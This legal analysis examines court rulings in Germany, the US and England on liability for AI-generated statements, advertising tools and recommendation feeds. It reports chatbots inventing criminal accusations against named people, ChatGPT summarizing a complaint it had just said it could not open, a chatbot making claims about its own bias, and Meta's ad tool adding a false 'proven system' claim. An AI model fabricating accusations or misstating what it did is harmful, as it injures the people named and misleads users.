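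In assessing control, the Munich judges asked who could change the system, while the Berlin judges asked who determined the content of the answer. Both courts described Google accurately, since it decides how its AI works but does not choose the individual sentence. In 2013 the BGH found that Google's program had formed the combinations, even though these depended on what users had typed. The Berlin judgment does not discuss that ruling. In a copyright case, a German court also held the operators of a language model responsible for its outputs because the operators control those outputs, at least when users enter simple prompts (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The Berlin view of control suits a trademark claim, which requires the defendant to direct the use of a sign. For a claim about reputation, the Munich view is closer to the BGH's reasoning.

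The facts also differed. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's analysis, argues that the judgments are not necessarily contradictory, because the Berlin texts largely stayed within the search results while the Munich overview went beyond them. This is partly convincing. The perfume company objected to any mention of its brands in these texts, whatever the source, and did not complain of invented facts. It also expressly did not rely on Google failing to act after a notice.

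But the distinction does not settle what happens when an overview faithfully summarizes a false web page. Under the Berlin reasoning, that overview is a search result, and Google would have to act only after notice of an obvious violation. The Munich judges' remarks about the customer reviews suggest that rewording a claim may be enough to adopt it. This difference would matter more than invented facts to the operator of a news site or company database that uses software to rewrite its sources, since the operator will publish many faithful summaries and some of the sources will be wrong.

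Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could lead to overly restrictive moderation. The BGH had a similar concern about search results in 2018. That concern is weaker for overviews, because Google can withhold a generated text without removing any links from the search results. Withholding an answer would be a greater loss on a service that offers only generated answers.

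### The appeal

Google announced that it would appeal against the Munich judgment (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 12 June 2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to 12 June, but the judgment itself is dated 28 May. The appeal goes to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Under section 542 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, interim injunction proceedings cannot go beyond that court, so the BGH would rule on AI Overviews only if one of the parties also brought a full action. The autocomplete dispute reached the BGH this way. The founder obtained an interim order in May 2010, and the BGH ruled in the full action three years later.

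## Fault when nobody wrote the false sentence: defamation in the United States

The Munich court could order Google to stop without asking whether anyone at Google had been careless. In the United States, a defamation plaintiff has to prove fault, which is hard when no employee knew the false sentence existed.

### Two standards of fault

A defamation plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about the plaintiff, communicated it to at least one other person (publication), was at fault and, in most cases, caused harm. A chatbot's private answer to one user can count as publication, but not if the only person who ever receives it is the plaintiff. Some states presume harm from especially serious accusations, while others, such as Tennessee, require proof.

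Private plaintiffs usually have to prove only negligence. Public figures must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, a stricter standard that comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The US Supreme Court called this standard "actual malice", although it doesn't require ill will. The Court later explained that a publisher is reckless if it publishes despite serious doubts about the truth. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than normally applies in civil cases. If the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must also show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. In *Sullivan*, articles in the newspaper's own files contradicted the advertisement it had printed, but that did not prove that the staff who accepted the advertisement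 knew it was wrong.

Actual malice therefore depends on what somebody thought about a statement, and usually nobody has thought about a generated statement. The staff may know the error rate, but a person who knows that 2% of answers are false still has good reason to believe any particular answer. The argument for actual malice would be stronger if the company had found in testing that a certain type of answer is usually wrong. If 60% of the tested answers accusing small companies of fraud were false, the manager who left the feature on would know that each such answer was probably false.

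Negligence is easier to apply but also needs adjusting. In an ordinary case, a court asks whether the reporter called the subject or read the documents. Software makes such checks only if somebody builds them in, so the court has to examine how people set the system up. It also needs a benchmark for reasonable care in an industry with few settled practices.

### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia trial court issued one of the first rulings to apply both standards to a chatbot. Journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. He gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link and produced the false information only after further queries. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had also told Riehl that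 it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

The summary described an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation as its treasurer. Walters had never been its treasurer, and the real complaint did not accuse him of anything. Riehl found this out within about an hour and a half and never published the claim.

Walters sued OpenAI in 2023. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court refused to dismiss the case early and did not explain why. On 19 May 2025, after the parties exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning it won without a trial. The Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, in *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), found no report of an appeal as of 15 November 2026.

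Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. Riehl had seen the general disclaimers and a response from ChatGPT that it couldn't read the document, and he knew from experience that its output was sometimes fabricated. He also did not believe the accusation. This reasoning depends heavily on who Riehl was, because a stranger to the foundation who saw only the finished summary would have had much less reason to doubt it.

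Her second ground was fault. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her standard for negligence, which compares OpenAI's procedures with those "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have employed", given the skill and experience normal in its profession. Walters offered no evidence of what those procedures were, and argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would produce falsehoods. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports a related argument, that OpenAI's many warnings proved it knew its output was unreliable. Cason replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise OpenAI would be strictly liable, meaning liable for every error however much care it took.

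Walters also failed to prove actual malice, which Cason required because Walters's radio show had made him a public figure. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not call an expert to dispute that description.

Finally, Walters conceded in his deposition that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction, and presumed damages would have required actual malice.

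The negligence ruling is narrow because Walters lost for lack of evidence. Another plaintiff could call an expert to describe a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. An obvious one here was software that stops the model from summarizing a document it has just failed to open. A different weakness, according to Eric Goldman's blog, is that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard and so will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may not be able to afford to. Courts in other negligence cases have held that a whole industry can be careless, but Cason's test leaves less room for that argument because it refers to the normal skill of the profession.

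The blog also reads the ruling as implying that efforts to reduce false output rule out actual malice altogether. Such a rule would be too broad, because a company can work hard on its overall error rate and still ignore a letter about a particular falsehood.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google ignored several such warnings. His complaint, filed in the Delaware Superior Court in October 2025, lists 22 outputs from Google's AI tools, including claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, raped a minor and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

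The 22 outputs in Starbuck's suit date from August to October 2025, well after Google merged Bard, its first chatbot, into its Gemini tools in February 2024, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the claims as concerning Bard. Bard is relevant because Starbuck had already warned Google about its statements. In December 2023, he complained about them publicly and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck then sent two notices that reached Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 outputs appeared two days after the second notice.

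Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not shown who received the outputs, alleged facts amounting to actual malice, or properly alleged damages. It assumed for this motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and it did not rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects services carrying other people's content. Judge Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Her decision is preliminary. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, a lower standard than in federal court.

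To show publication, Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements and that two people had approached him about things Google's AI had told them. Adams did not require him to name them. Google relied on *Walters*, but she noted that Delaware law doesn't require readers to have believed a statement, and that the Georgia court had ruled only after seeing the evidence. She also could not give weight to Google's disclaimers before knowing what they said and which users had seen them.

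Google's motion challenged Starbuck's claim of damages, but his account of fearing an attack was enough to allege emotional distress, even if Tennessee law applied.

### A chatbot's output as evidence of intent

Starbuck cites the chatbot's own output as evidence. He alleges that it said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. He offers the first claim as proof of publication and the second as proof of Google's state of mind.

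Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe what the AI said about its own programming after arguing that it constantly lied about him. Google also suggested that he had manipulated the AI into giving that answer. Adams replied that she could not draw conclusions in Google's favour before seeing any evidence, and that the AI might be able to examine its own programming and report accurately on what it found. She called the theory "sensational" but allowed it to proceed.

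The chatbot's admission is unlikely to be enough on its own at the evidence stage. A language model generates statements about its maker the same way it generates statements about Starbuck, by choosing likely words. It can't count the people who received a falsehood unless somebody has connected it to Google's usage records, and the opinion doesn't describe such a connection. Even a real bias would not prove that anyone intended it, since training can produce hostile behaviour that nobody at the company wanted. The admission is more useful as a reason to request documents. If Google's engineers did build in a bias, their messages and test results would be far better evidence than the chatbot's description.

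The notices are the stronger part of the case, though they have gaps. Starbuck did not attach them to his complaint, so the court does not know whether they mentioned the same accusations. He must also eventually show that the people responsible for the outputs had actual malice, but his letters went to lawyers. Google argued that this defeated his claim. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the outputs, especially since running such a system is a team effort. If only the engineers' knowledge counts, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints away from them.

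### Keene and Wolf River

A federal case in Illinois raises the same issue under the stricter federal standard. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, sued Google over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence for murder. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a post on the small blog Bot Mutiny, reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Google had cited its disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes", but the judge found that the parties disputed whether the disclaimer had appeared. Keene is treated as a limited public figure and must prove actual malice. In an amended complaint of 14 October, he says that he first complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologized, and that an overview still said he was serving a life sentence in June 2026.

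*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may test negligence more directly. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the solar contractor noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google's search results that the contractor had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the contractor. The contractor sued Google in Ramsey County District Court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. On 9 January 2026, a federal judge sent it back because Google had moved it too late. Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) explains that a letter claiming over $24 million in damages had already shown Google that the case qualified for federal court. As of 15 November, 報新聞 had found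 no report of a state court ruling on the merits.

Wolf River alleges that readers believed the falsehood and that it lost business, both of which were missing from Walters's case. Wolf River is probably also a private figure, in which case it would not need to prove actual malice to recover its losses.

### Where to look for fault

Legal scholars began proposing answers before most of these cases. In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), Nina Brown argues that the fault standards of defamation law fit chatbots poorly, and that courts should borrow from product liability and ask whether the developer could reasonably have built a safer system. Eugene Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), also thinks that private plaintiffs could base negligence claims on a poor design. A better design might, for example, use software to check that a quotation exists before the chatbot attributes it to someone.

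For public figures, Volokh focuses on what happens after a complaint. Suppose a politician shows a company that its chatbot keeps reporting a conviction that never happened. If the company does nothing, its staff are knowingly letting the system repeat a specific falsehood, which looks much more like ordinary actual malice. But the complaint has to be convincing, because people also deny true accusations. A company that investigates and honestly believes the chatbot's statement does not have actual malice.

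Walters himself proposed finding fault in the decision to release. Cason objects that all language models make errors, so a court could end up punishing a company for errors that nobody knows how to prevent. That objection applies in some degree to every approach, but it succeeds against Walters's version because he would have made every release negligent. A narrower version would survive it. For example, a company might be careless to release a tool for background checks after tests had shown that it often confused people with similar names.

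A plaintiff who blames the system's design must identify a precaution the company could reasonably have taken and show that it would probably have prevented the error. The company is therefore not liable for errors that would have happened anyway. If a source-checking filter would have caught 70% of invented accusations, a plaintiff with no better evidence could argue that it would probably have caught theirs. If it would have caught only 30%, that plaintiff would probably lose, even if leaving out the filter was unreasonable.

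Liability after notice avoids the objection better, since the company knows what to stop, but it is hard to decide how much a notice covers. The software writes each answer afresh, so blocking one sentence is not enough. It is fair to expect that a year after being told its report of a life sentence for Keene was false, Google would no longer repeat it. But Keene also objects to an overview from September 2026 that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which is a different accusation. If one notice made a company liable for everything its system later said about a person, the safest course would be to stop answering questions about anyone who complains, including people with something to hide.

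*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) urges courts to consider which technical designs their rulings will encourage. This is a good reason not to treat a company's knowledge of its error rate as fault in itself, since that would discourage companies from measuring it. Notice is probably the best basis for claims by public figures. It does little for a business like Wolf River, whose customers had left before the business knew what to complain about. A negligence claim based on design is more useful to such plaintiffs.

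### Publishing to everyone

*Walters* helps a deployer much less if its pipeline publishes automatically to the public. Riehl saw the failed attempts and the warnings before he saw the accusation. Someone who reads a finished article on a news site sees none of that, and a line at the bottom saying AI helped write it is a much weaker warning. The plaintiff can also prove publication more easily. Adams cites a federal appeals decision under which courts presume that somebody read an article in a circulated periodical.

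Negligence also becomes easier to prove. Walters could not say what a reasonable publisher of chatbot answers does, but many editors could testify about what a reasonable news publisher does before accusing a company of fraud. Reuters, for example, has journalists verify AI-generated content before publication, so a site that skips this step would have to explain why its own precautions were adequate.

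The actual malice standard has the opposite effect and can favor a site where nobody reads the stories, because such a site has no editor who might have approved a story despite serious doubts about it. The Supreme Court has limited this advantage by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice, but mere failure to investigate is not enough. Removing human review to save money would probably not count as actual malice unless the deployer had reason to think that the stories were often false.

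Courts generally judge actual malice at the moment of publication, so a complaint about an article already online is weak evidence of what the publisher knew when the article appeared. Some courts, however, treat a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice, according to Adams. If a chatbot repeats the accusation the next day, or a pipeline puts it into a new article, that is a new publication made after the warning. A deployer therefore needs to correct the material its pipeline draws on as well as the published page.

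### Publication and serious harm in England

English defamation law does not require the claimant to prove fault, so it matters less at the start that no person wrote the statement. The claimant must show that the defendant published it and, under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, that it caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. For a business, serious harm means serious financial loss.

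Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media-law blog Inforrm, thinks a case like Walters's would struggle in England because the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it. Harm from chatbot answers is also harder to prove in general, since the answers vary between users and a claimant may not be able to find out how many people saw a damaging version. She thinks it is unsettled who counts as the publisher, and she expects disclaimers to become less effective as people come to trust AI more. Wolf River's alleged facts would fit the English test much better, because they include customers who read the claim and cancelled.

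Automatic publication to a large audience makes both requirements easier to meet, and the deployer then needs a defence. It can try to prove that the statement was true. Failing that, it can rely on section 4 of the Act, which protects a publisher who reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. A deployer whose staff never saw the statement will find it hard to show that any of them held that belief.

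## Altering and ranking what other people wrote

Many pipelines select, order or edit material that has human authors, unlike the falsehoods about Walters and Starbuck. A company running such a pipeline can argue that it only passed the words on. American courts first considered this argument for online services in the 1990s.

### CompuServe, Prodigy and Section 230

CompuServe, an early online service, let subscribers read Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. An outside company wrote and uploaded it, and CompuServe had no opportunity to review it first. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York held that CompuServe was a distributor, like a library or a newsstand. A distributor is liable for defamation only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamatory statement, and CompuServe won because it did not.

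Its competitor Prodigy took more care and fared worse in court. Prodigy had guidelines for its bulletin boards, software that screened messages for offensive language, and board leaders who could delete posts. Users posted about 60,000 messages a day, too many for the staff to read. An anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court treated Prodigy as the publisher of that accusation. As Keenan and Rushing (2025) recount in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc*, the court did so because Prodigy advertised its control over content and because it screened and edited messages. A publisher, unlike a distributor, could be liable for a statement it knew nothing about.

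After these rulings, the safest policy for an online service was to read and filter nothing. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under its main provision, nobody who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". Nearly every website and app is an interactive computer service. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information".

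Because of the words "in whole or in part", one text can have two providers. If a scammer writes half of an advertisement and a platform's software writes the other half, the platform can't rely on the scammer's authorship, because the advertisement doesn't come only from "another" provider. Taken literally, though, the phrase would remove protection from a service that corrected a spelling mistake, so courts have had to decide how large a contribution makes a service a provider.

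Where Section 230 applies, it protects companies more than the German rule on search results does. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that AOL had taken too long to remove defamatory messages. A service can still win a lawsuit over a user's false post if it left the post online after receiving a complaint. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

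### Required answers and empty boxes

Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. Subscribers had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children by choosing from answers the company had written. The site used these answers to decide which listings each person saw. Subscribers could also write whatever they liked in a box for additional comments, where some stated racial or religious preferences. Housing groups sued, saying that all of this broke the laws against housing discrimination.

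In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 protected the comments box but not the required questions and answers or the search system built on them. The court asked whether a service "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct", which is the US test of whether a service helped create what makes third-party content unlawful. To use the site, people had to supply the information that the housing groups called discriminatory, but the blank comments box did not prompt them to write anything unlawful.

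Roommates.com won the case anyway, because in 2012 the same court held that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate. A company that loses Section 230 protection can still raise any ordinary defence.

A company may also contribute materially through its dealings with suppliers. EZ Lynk runs an app store for software that changes how a car performs, including programs that defeat emission controls. The US government sued, and in August 2025 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that Section 230 did not justify dismissing the case. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with a maker of such programs about two years before the store opened, and that the two ran a Facebook group together where drivers got help installing them. Goldman objects in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that every app store works with developers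 to make their apps compatible. That is a good objection to a rule based on technical help alone, but the government also alleged that EZ Lynk had sought out the makers of the unlawful programs.

### Tools that optimize or write advertisements

The mining billionaire Andrew Forrest says that since 2019 Facebook has carried advertisements in which scammers use his name and face to promote cryptocurrency. He sued Meta, Facebook's owner. In June 2024 Judge Pitts of the federal trial court for Northern California refused to dismiss the case. Forrest alleged that Meta's software combined images, text and audio, and used generative AI to produce the versions that people were most likely to click on. The judge found a factual dispute over whether these were neutral tools or had contributed to what made the advertisements illegal. Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto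 Ads* criticizes the ruling because Forrest had not clearly explained what the tools did.

The investors' complaint in *Bouck v. Meta* was more specific, describing three tools. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the description at length.

| Tool | What the software does | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible Format | Selects images and other content, and chooses the layout, the platform and how the ad appears to each user | The advertiser |
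| Dynamic Creative | Combines separate images, videos, text, audio and buttons into versions personalized for each viewer | The advertiser, in new combinations |
| Advantage+ Creative | Alters images, writes variations of the text for different audiences and adds buttons, such as one for joining a WhatsApp group | Partly Meta's AI |

According to the complaint, scammers used these tools to produce at least 86 variations of an advertisement featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America. She appeared to offer free trading lessons with daily returns of 30 to 40%. The advertisements led people who clicked to WhatsApp groups, where the scammers told them to buy shares in a small Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings. The share price fell from $7.90 on 29 January 2025 to 15 cents the next day. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

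On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Seeborg of the same trial court held that Section 230 did not justify dismissal. He cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that message and also offered new lines, including one about earning steady weekly income "with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the software would not have written such lines without a scammer's prompt, but held that the language was still Meta's creation.

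The experiment shows what the tool can do, but not what it wrote for these scammers. "Proven system" adds a false claim that was not in the request. If the software had only shortened a scammer's sentence, it would be much harder to say that Meta contributed to the fraud. The first two tools are also weaker evidence, because a fake endorsement is equally fake in any layout. They could still matter if, for example, Dynamic Creative placed a celebrity's photograph from one part of a campaign beside a quotation from another, which could create an endorsement that the advertiser had not written.

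Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. The tool's purpose is neutral in that sense, but Section 230 protection depends on who supplied the information. Users supplied all the text in the box on Roommates.com, whereas Advantage+ Creative supplies some of an advertisement's words. The lawyers also warn that treating Meta as an advertisement's creator, rather than just a contributor, would expose it to false advertising claims that don't require knowledge or intent. Seeborg didn't need to treat Meta as the creator to reject the Section 230 defence, because being responsible "in part" is enough. Whether Meta created the advertisement under advertising law is a separate question.

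### Why some plaintiffs still lost

On the day of the first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed a very similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Financial advisers complained that scammers had used their names and faces to promote Chinese shares, and alleged that Meta had amplified the advertisements with software that found the most receptive viewers. But they also said in their complaint that the scammers had made and uploaded the advertisements. Seeborg held that spreading a fraud written entirely by others was not a material contribution, and that the targeting tools were neutral.

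The advisers also argued that false endorsement was an intellectual property claim, which Section 230 does not bar, but in the Ninth Circuit that exception covers only established federal rights, such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. They relied on Meta's terms of service as well, but these contained rules for advertisers and general aims, with no specific promise by Meta to stop fraud. Seeborg gave them 21 days to file an amended complaint. Scammers may well have used the same AI tools in both schemes, so the two results reflect what the plaintiffs alleged more than any difference in Meta's conduct.

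The *Bouck* investors got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the fraudulent advertisements, but they lost three months later because of that argument. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA) bars large class actions brought under state law over false statements made in connection with buying or selling certain securities, including the shares in this case. Congress passed it to stop investors from evading the strict rules for federal securities suits. Meta pointed out that if it had helped write the advertisements, the investors were suing over its own false statements about an investment.

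The investors replied that the advertisements had not mentioned the Chinese company and had only persuaded them to join chat groups. Seeborg rejected this distinction in the second *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* ruling (11 June 2026), because the endorsements had made the groups look legitimate and the investors would not have joined or bought the shares without them. If the endorsements had made no difference, the claims would have failed for that reason instead. He dismissed the case without prejudice, so the investors may sue again in another form. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, doubts that they will bring a federal securities claim, because it would be hard to plead. He also reports that another judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground on 17 July. The investors in those cases have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors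 Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

SLUSA would not stop a class action by people who bought a fake medicine after seeing an AI-written advertisement, or affect Forrest's lawsuit over the use of his identity. His case is now in discovery, and on 10 August 2026 the court penalized Meta for failing to preserve data about how its tools had changed the scam advertisements. For any advertisement without complete delivery records, the court will assume that every optimization Meta's software created appeared in a version that users saw. Goldman quotes the judge as saying that any reasonable social media company would have known that such data was central to a Section 230 defence. Without a record of which words came from the customer and which from the model, a company may be unable to prove that it only passed on what the customer wrote.

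Companies will also find it harder to avoid this stage. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the appeals court held in a separate decision of the same date that a company whose Section 230 defence fails at the start of a case must wait until the end to appeal. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, reports that Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

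### Software that removes posts

A company that uses AI to remove posts is much safer legally than one that uses it to write them. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024), the Northern California court held that X kept the protection of Section 230 even though it used AI to moderate content. According to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court found no authority for denying platforms this protection because they use AI.

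This follows from the statute's history. Prodigy's screening program was a primitive form of automated moderation, and Congress meant to encourage such screening. A moderation model may make bad decisions that nobody at the company foresaw, but the posts that remain are still the users' words. This changes if the software rewrites a post to make it acceptable. Removing an insult would rarely create a new legal problem, but removing "not" from "he was not convicted" would turn a true statement into a defamatory one, and the company's software would have supplied the falsehood.

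### Ranking as publishing

Most courts treat ranking as part of publishing. M.P., who sued Meta, is the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, one of nine people whom the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered in a South Carolina church in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's software promoted divisive posts to keep users engaged and had shown Roof material that radicalized him. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for South Carolina and four other states, held that Section 230 barred her state-law claims. The majority compared Facebook to a newspaper whose editors put the stories most likely to sell on the front page, and considered this the same kind of decision whether or not it is automated.

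Even without Section 230, M.P. would have lost, because she had not plausibly connected Roof's use of Facebook to the murders. On 6 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, as Curley (2025) reported in *Justices Won't Revive Church Shooting Claims Against Meta*. That refusal left the decision in place without approving its reasoning.

The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026) on 28 April. Two members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, sought at least $150 billion for Facebook's alleged role in the violence against their people. They argued that Facebook helped create hatred as well as spread it, because its software gave a wider audience to posts that drew strong reactions, and users who saw this learned to write more of them.

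The court applied the material contribution test and found that Facebook had provided an empty box, like the one Roommates.com provided for comments. Facebook did not ask for or require hateful posts, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that its software treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other popular ones. The likes and comments came from users. This last step is the least convincing, because Meta decided that those reactions should get a post more readers. A ranking goal can influence what people write without requiring them to write anything, and the contrast between a menu and an empty box doesn't capture that influence very well.

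All three judges on the panel wrote or joined separate opinions saying that the Ninth Circuit had stretched Section 230 too far, although precedent bound them to rule for Meta. Judge Berzon would protect decisions to publish, alter or withdraw a post, but not recommendations, which she compares to the work of a direct marketer or a matchmaker. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta was opposing that request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). In a Nevada case, Meta has asked the Supreme Court to decide what Section 230 bars (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

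### Recommendation as the platform's own speech

The opposing view grew out of a free-speech dispute over Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts for fuller analysis. But a majority said that a platform makes "expressive choices" when it uses its own standards and guidelines to decide which posts its feed shows and in what order. The First Amendment protects such choices, even when software carries them out.

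The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they appear to want without applying any content standards. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the majority, raised a related doubt about AI. She suggested that if a company tells a model to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines which posts qualify, the removals are less closely connected to any person's opinion.

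Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, decided *Anderson v. TikTok*. A ten-year-old girl had died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves. TikTok had recommended a video of it to her, and her mother sued. Relying on *Moody*, the court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression and not information from "another" provider, so Section 230 did not bar the mother's claims based on them. Berzon agrees with this reasoning.

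Platforms describe their feeds as their own speech when a state tries to regulate them, and as other people's speech when an injured person sues. A newspaper can't use both arguments. The First Amendment protects its choice of which readers' letters to print, but it may still have to pay damages for a libel in a letter it prints.

The newspaper example shows that free-speech protection and liability can go together, but not that they must. Congress passed Section 230 to treat online services differently from newspapers. Prodigy's guidelines and screening program were expressive choices of the kind *Moody* describes. If those choices turned users' posts into Prodigy's own information, Section 230 would fail to protect the company whose defeat led Congress to pass it. The statute's definitions also expressly include services with tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which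 supports protection for ranking. The word "digest" does not by itself protect AI summaries, because the definition only describes who can use the protection and does not turn a sentence written by the company's model into somebody else's information.

*Anderson* also relies on *Moody*, even though TikTok's feed may be of a kind that *Moody* left undecided. The Third Circuit noted that TikTok's software used demographic and other data as well as the girl's past activity, but these are all facts about the viewer rather than standards for judging videos.

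A narrower version of the argument is more persuasive. Judge Rushing, who dissented in part in the *M.P.* case, agreed that Section 230 protects the ordering of posts, but thought Facebook speaks for itself when it tells someone to join a particular group. Facebook, rather than a user, writes that suggestion. The majority did not decide the point, because M.P. had not alleged that Roof joined a group on Facebook's recommendation. On Rushing's approach, a company is accountable for what it communicates by recommending something. When it ranks a post high in a feed, it communicates little more than "you may like this", which is usually true.

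California requires parental consent before a platform gives minors feeds driven by their personal data. Meta, TikTok and Google claimed that this violated their right to free speech, but on 5 August 2026, in *Meta v. Bonta*, Judge Davila of the Northern California court refused to suspend the law. He called such feeds "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", not an expression of the platforms' views. The case is on appeal. Crowell & Moring infer from the decision that such feeds should keep the protection of Section 230, although Davila did not address that question.

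If courts made the two questions depend on each other in this way, a company that ranked posts by its own standards would have free-speech rights but lose Section 230 protection. A company that let user behaviour decide everything, as X's For You feed nearly does by ranking posts by predicted engagement, would keep that protection but lack free-speech rights. Companies worried about lawsuits would then have a reason to take human judgment out of their feeds, much the same incentive the *Prodigy* ruling created. It makes more sense to keep the questions separate and ask under Section 230 only who supplied the information that caused the harm.

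### Neutral software and knowledge

Even without Section 230, a plaintiff has to prove a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies without deciding whether Section 230 protected them. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies knowingly gave substantial assistance to the attack. The companies knew that Islamic State used their services, but their recommendation software matched any content with users likely to want it and was "agnostic" about the content. The Court decided only that running a neutral algorithm, with general knowledge that criminals use it, did not amount to aiding this attack, although people sometimes cite *Taamneh* as if it made such algorithms immune.

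In the first *Bouck* ruling, which dealt with aiding fraud under California law, Judge Seeborg allowed an inference of more specific knowledge. Meta reviews advertisements before they run, and he thought the ones with Subramanian were so absurd that a jury could infer Meta knew they were fraudulent after reviewing them. Meta answered that the review was largely automated. Seeborg rejected this argument, reasoning that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance because a program had done the first check.

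Tushnet objects in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that this penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of no review. As far as the complaint shows, she is right that nobody at Meta knew about these particular advertisements. A program can process a sentence without any employee learning what it says. If every automated scan counted as knowledge, a company that checked its customers' material would again be worse off than one that did not. The investors' negligence claim, which Seeborg also allowed at that stage, fits the facts better because it depends on whether a reasonable company would have set up its review to catch an advertisement in which a celebrity promises 30% a day, rather than on what Meta knew.

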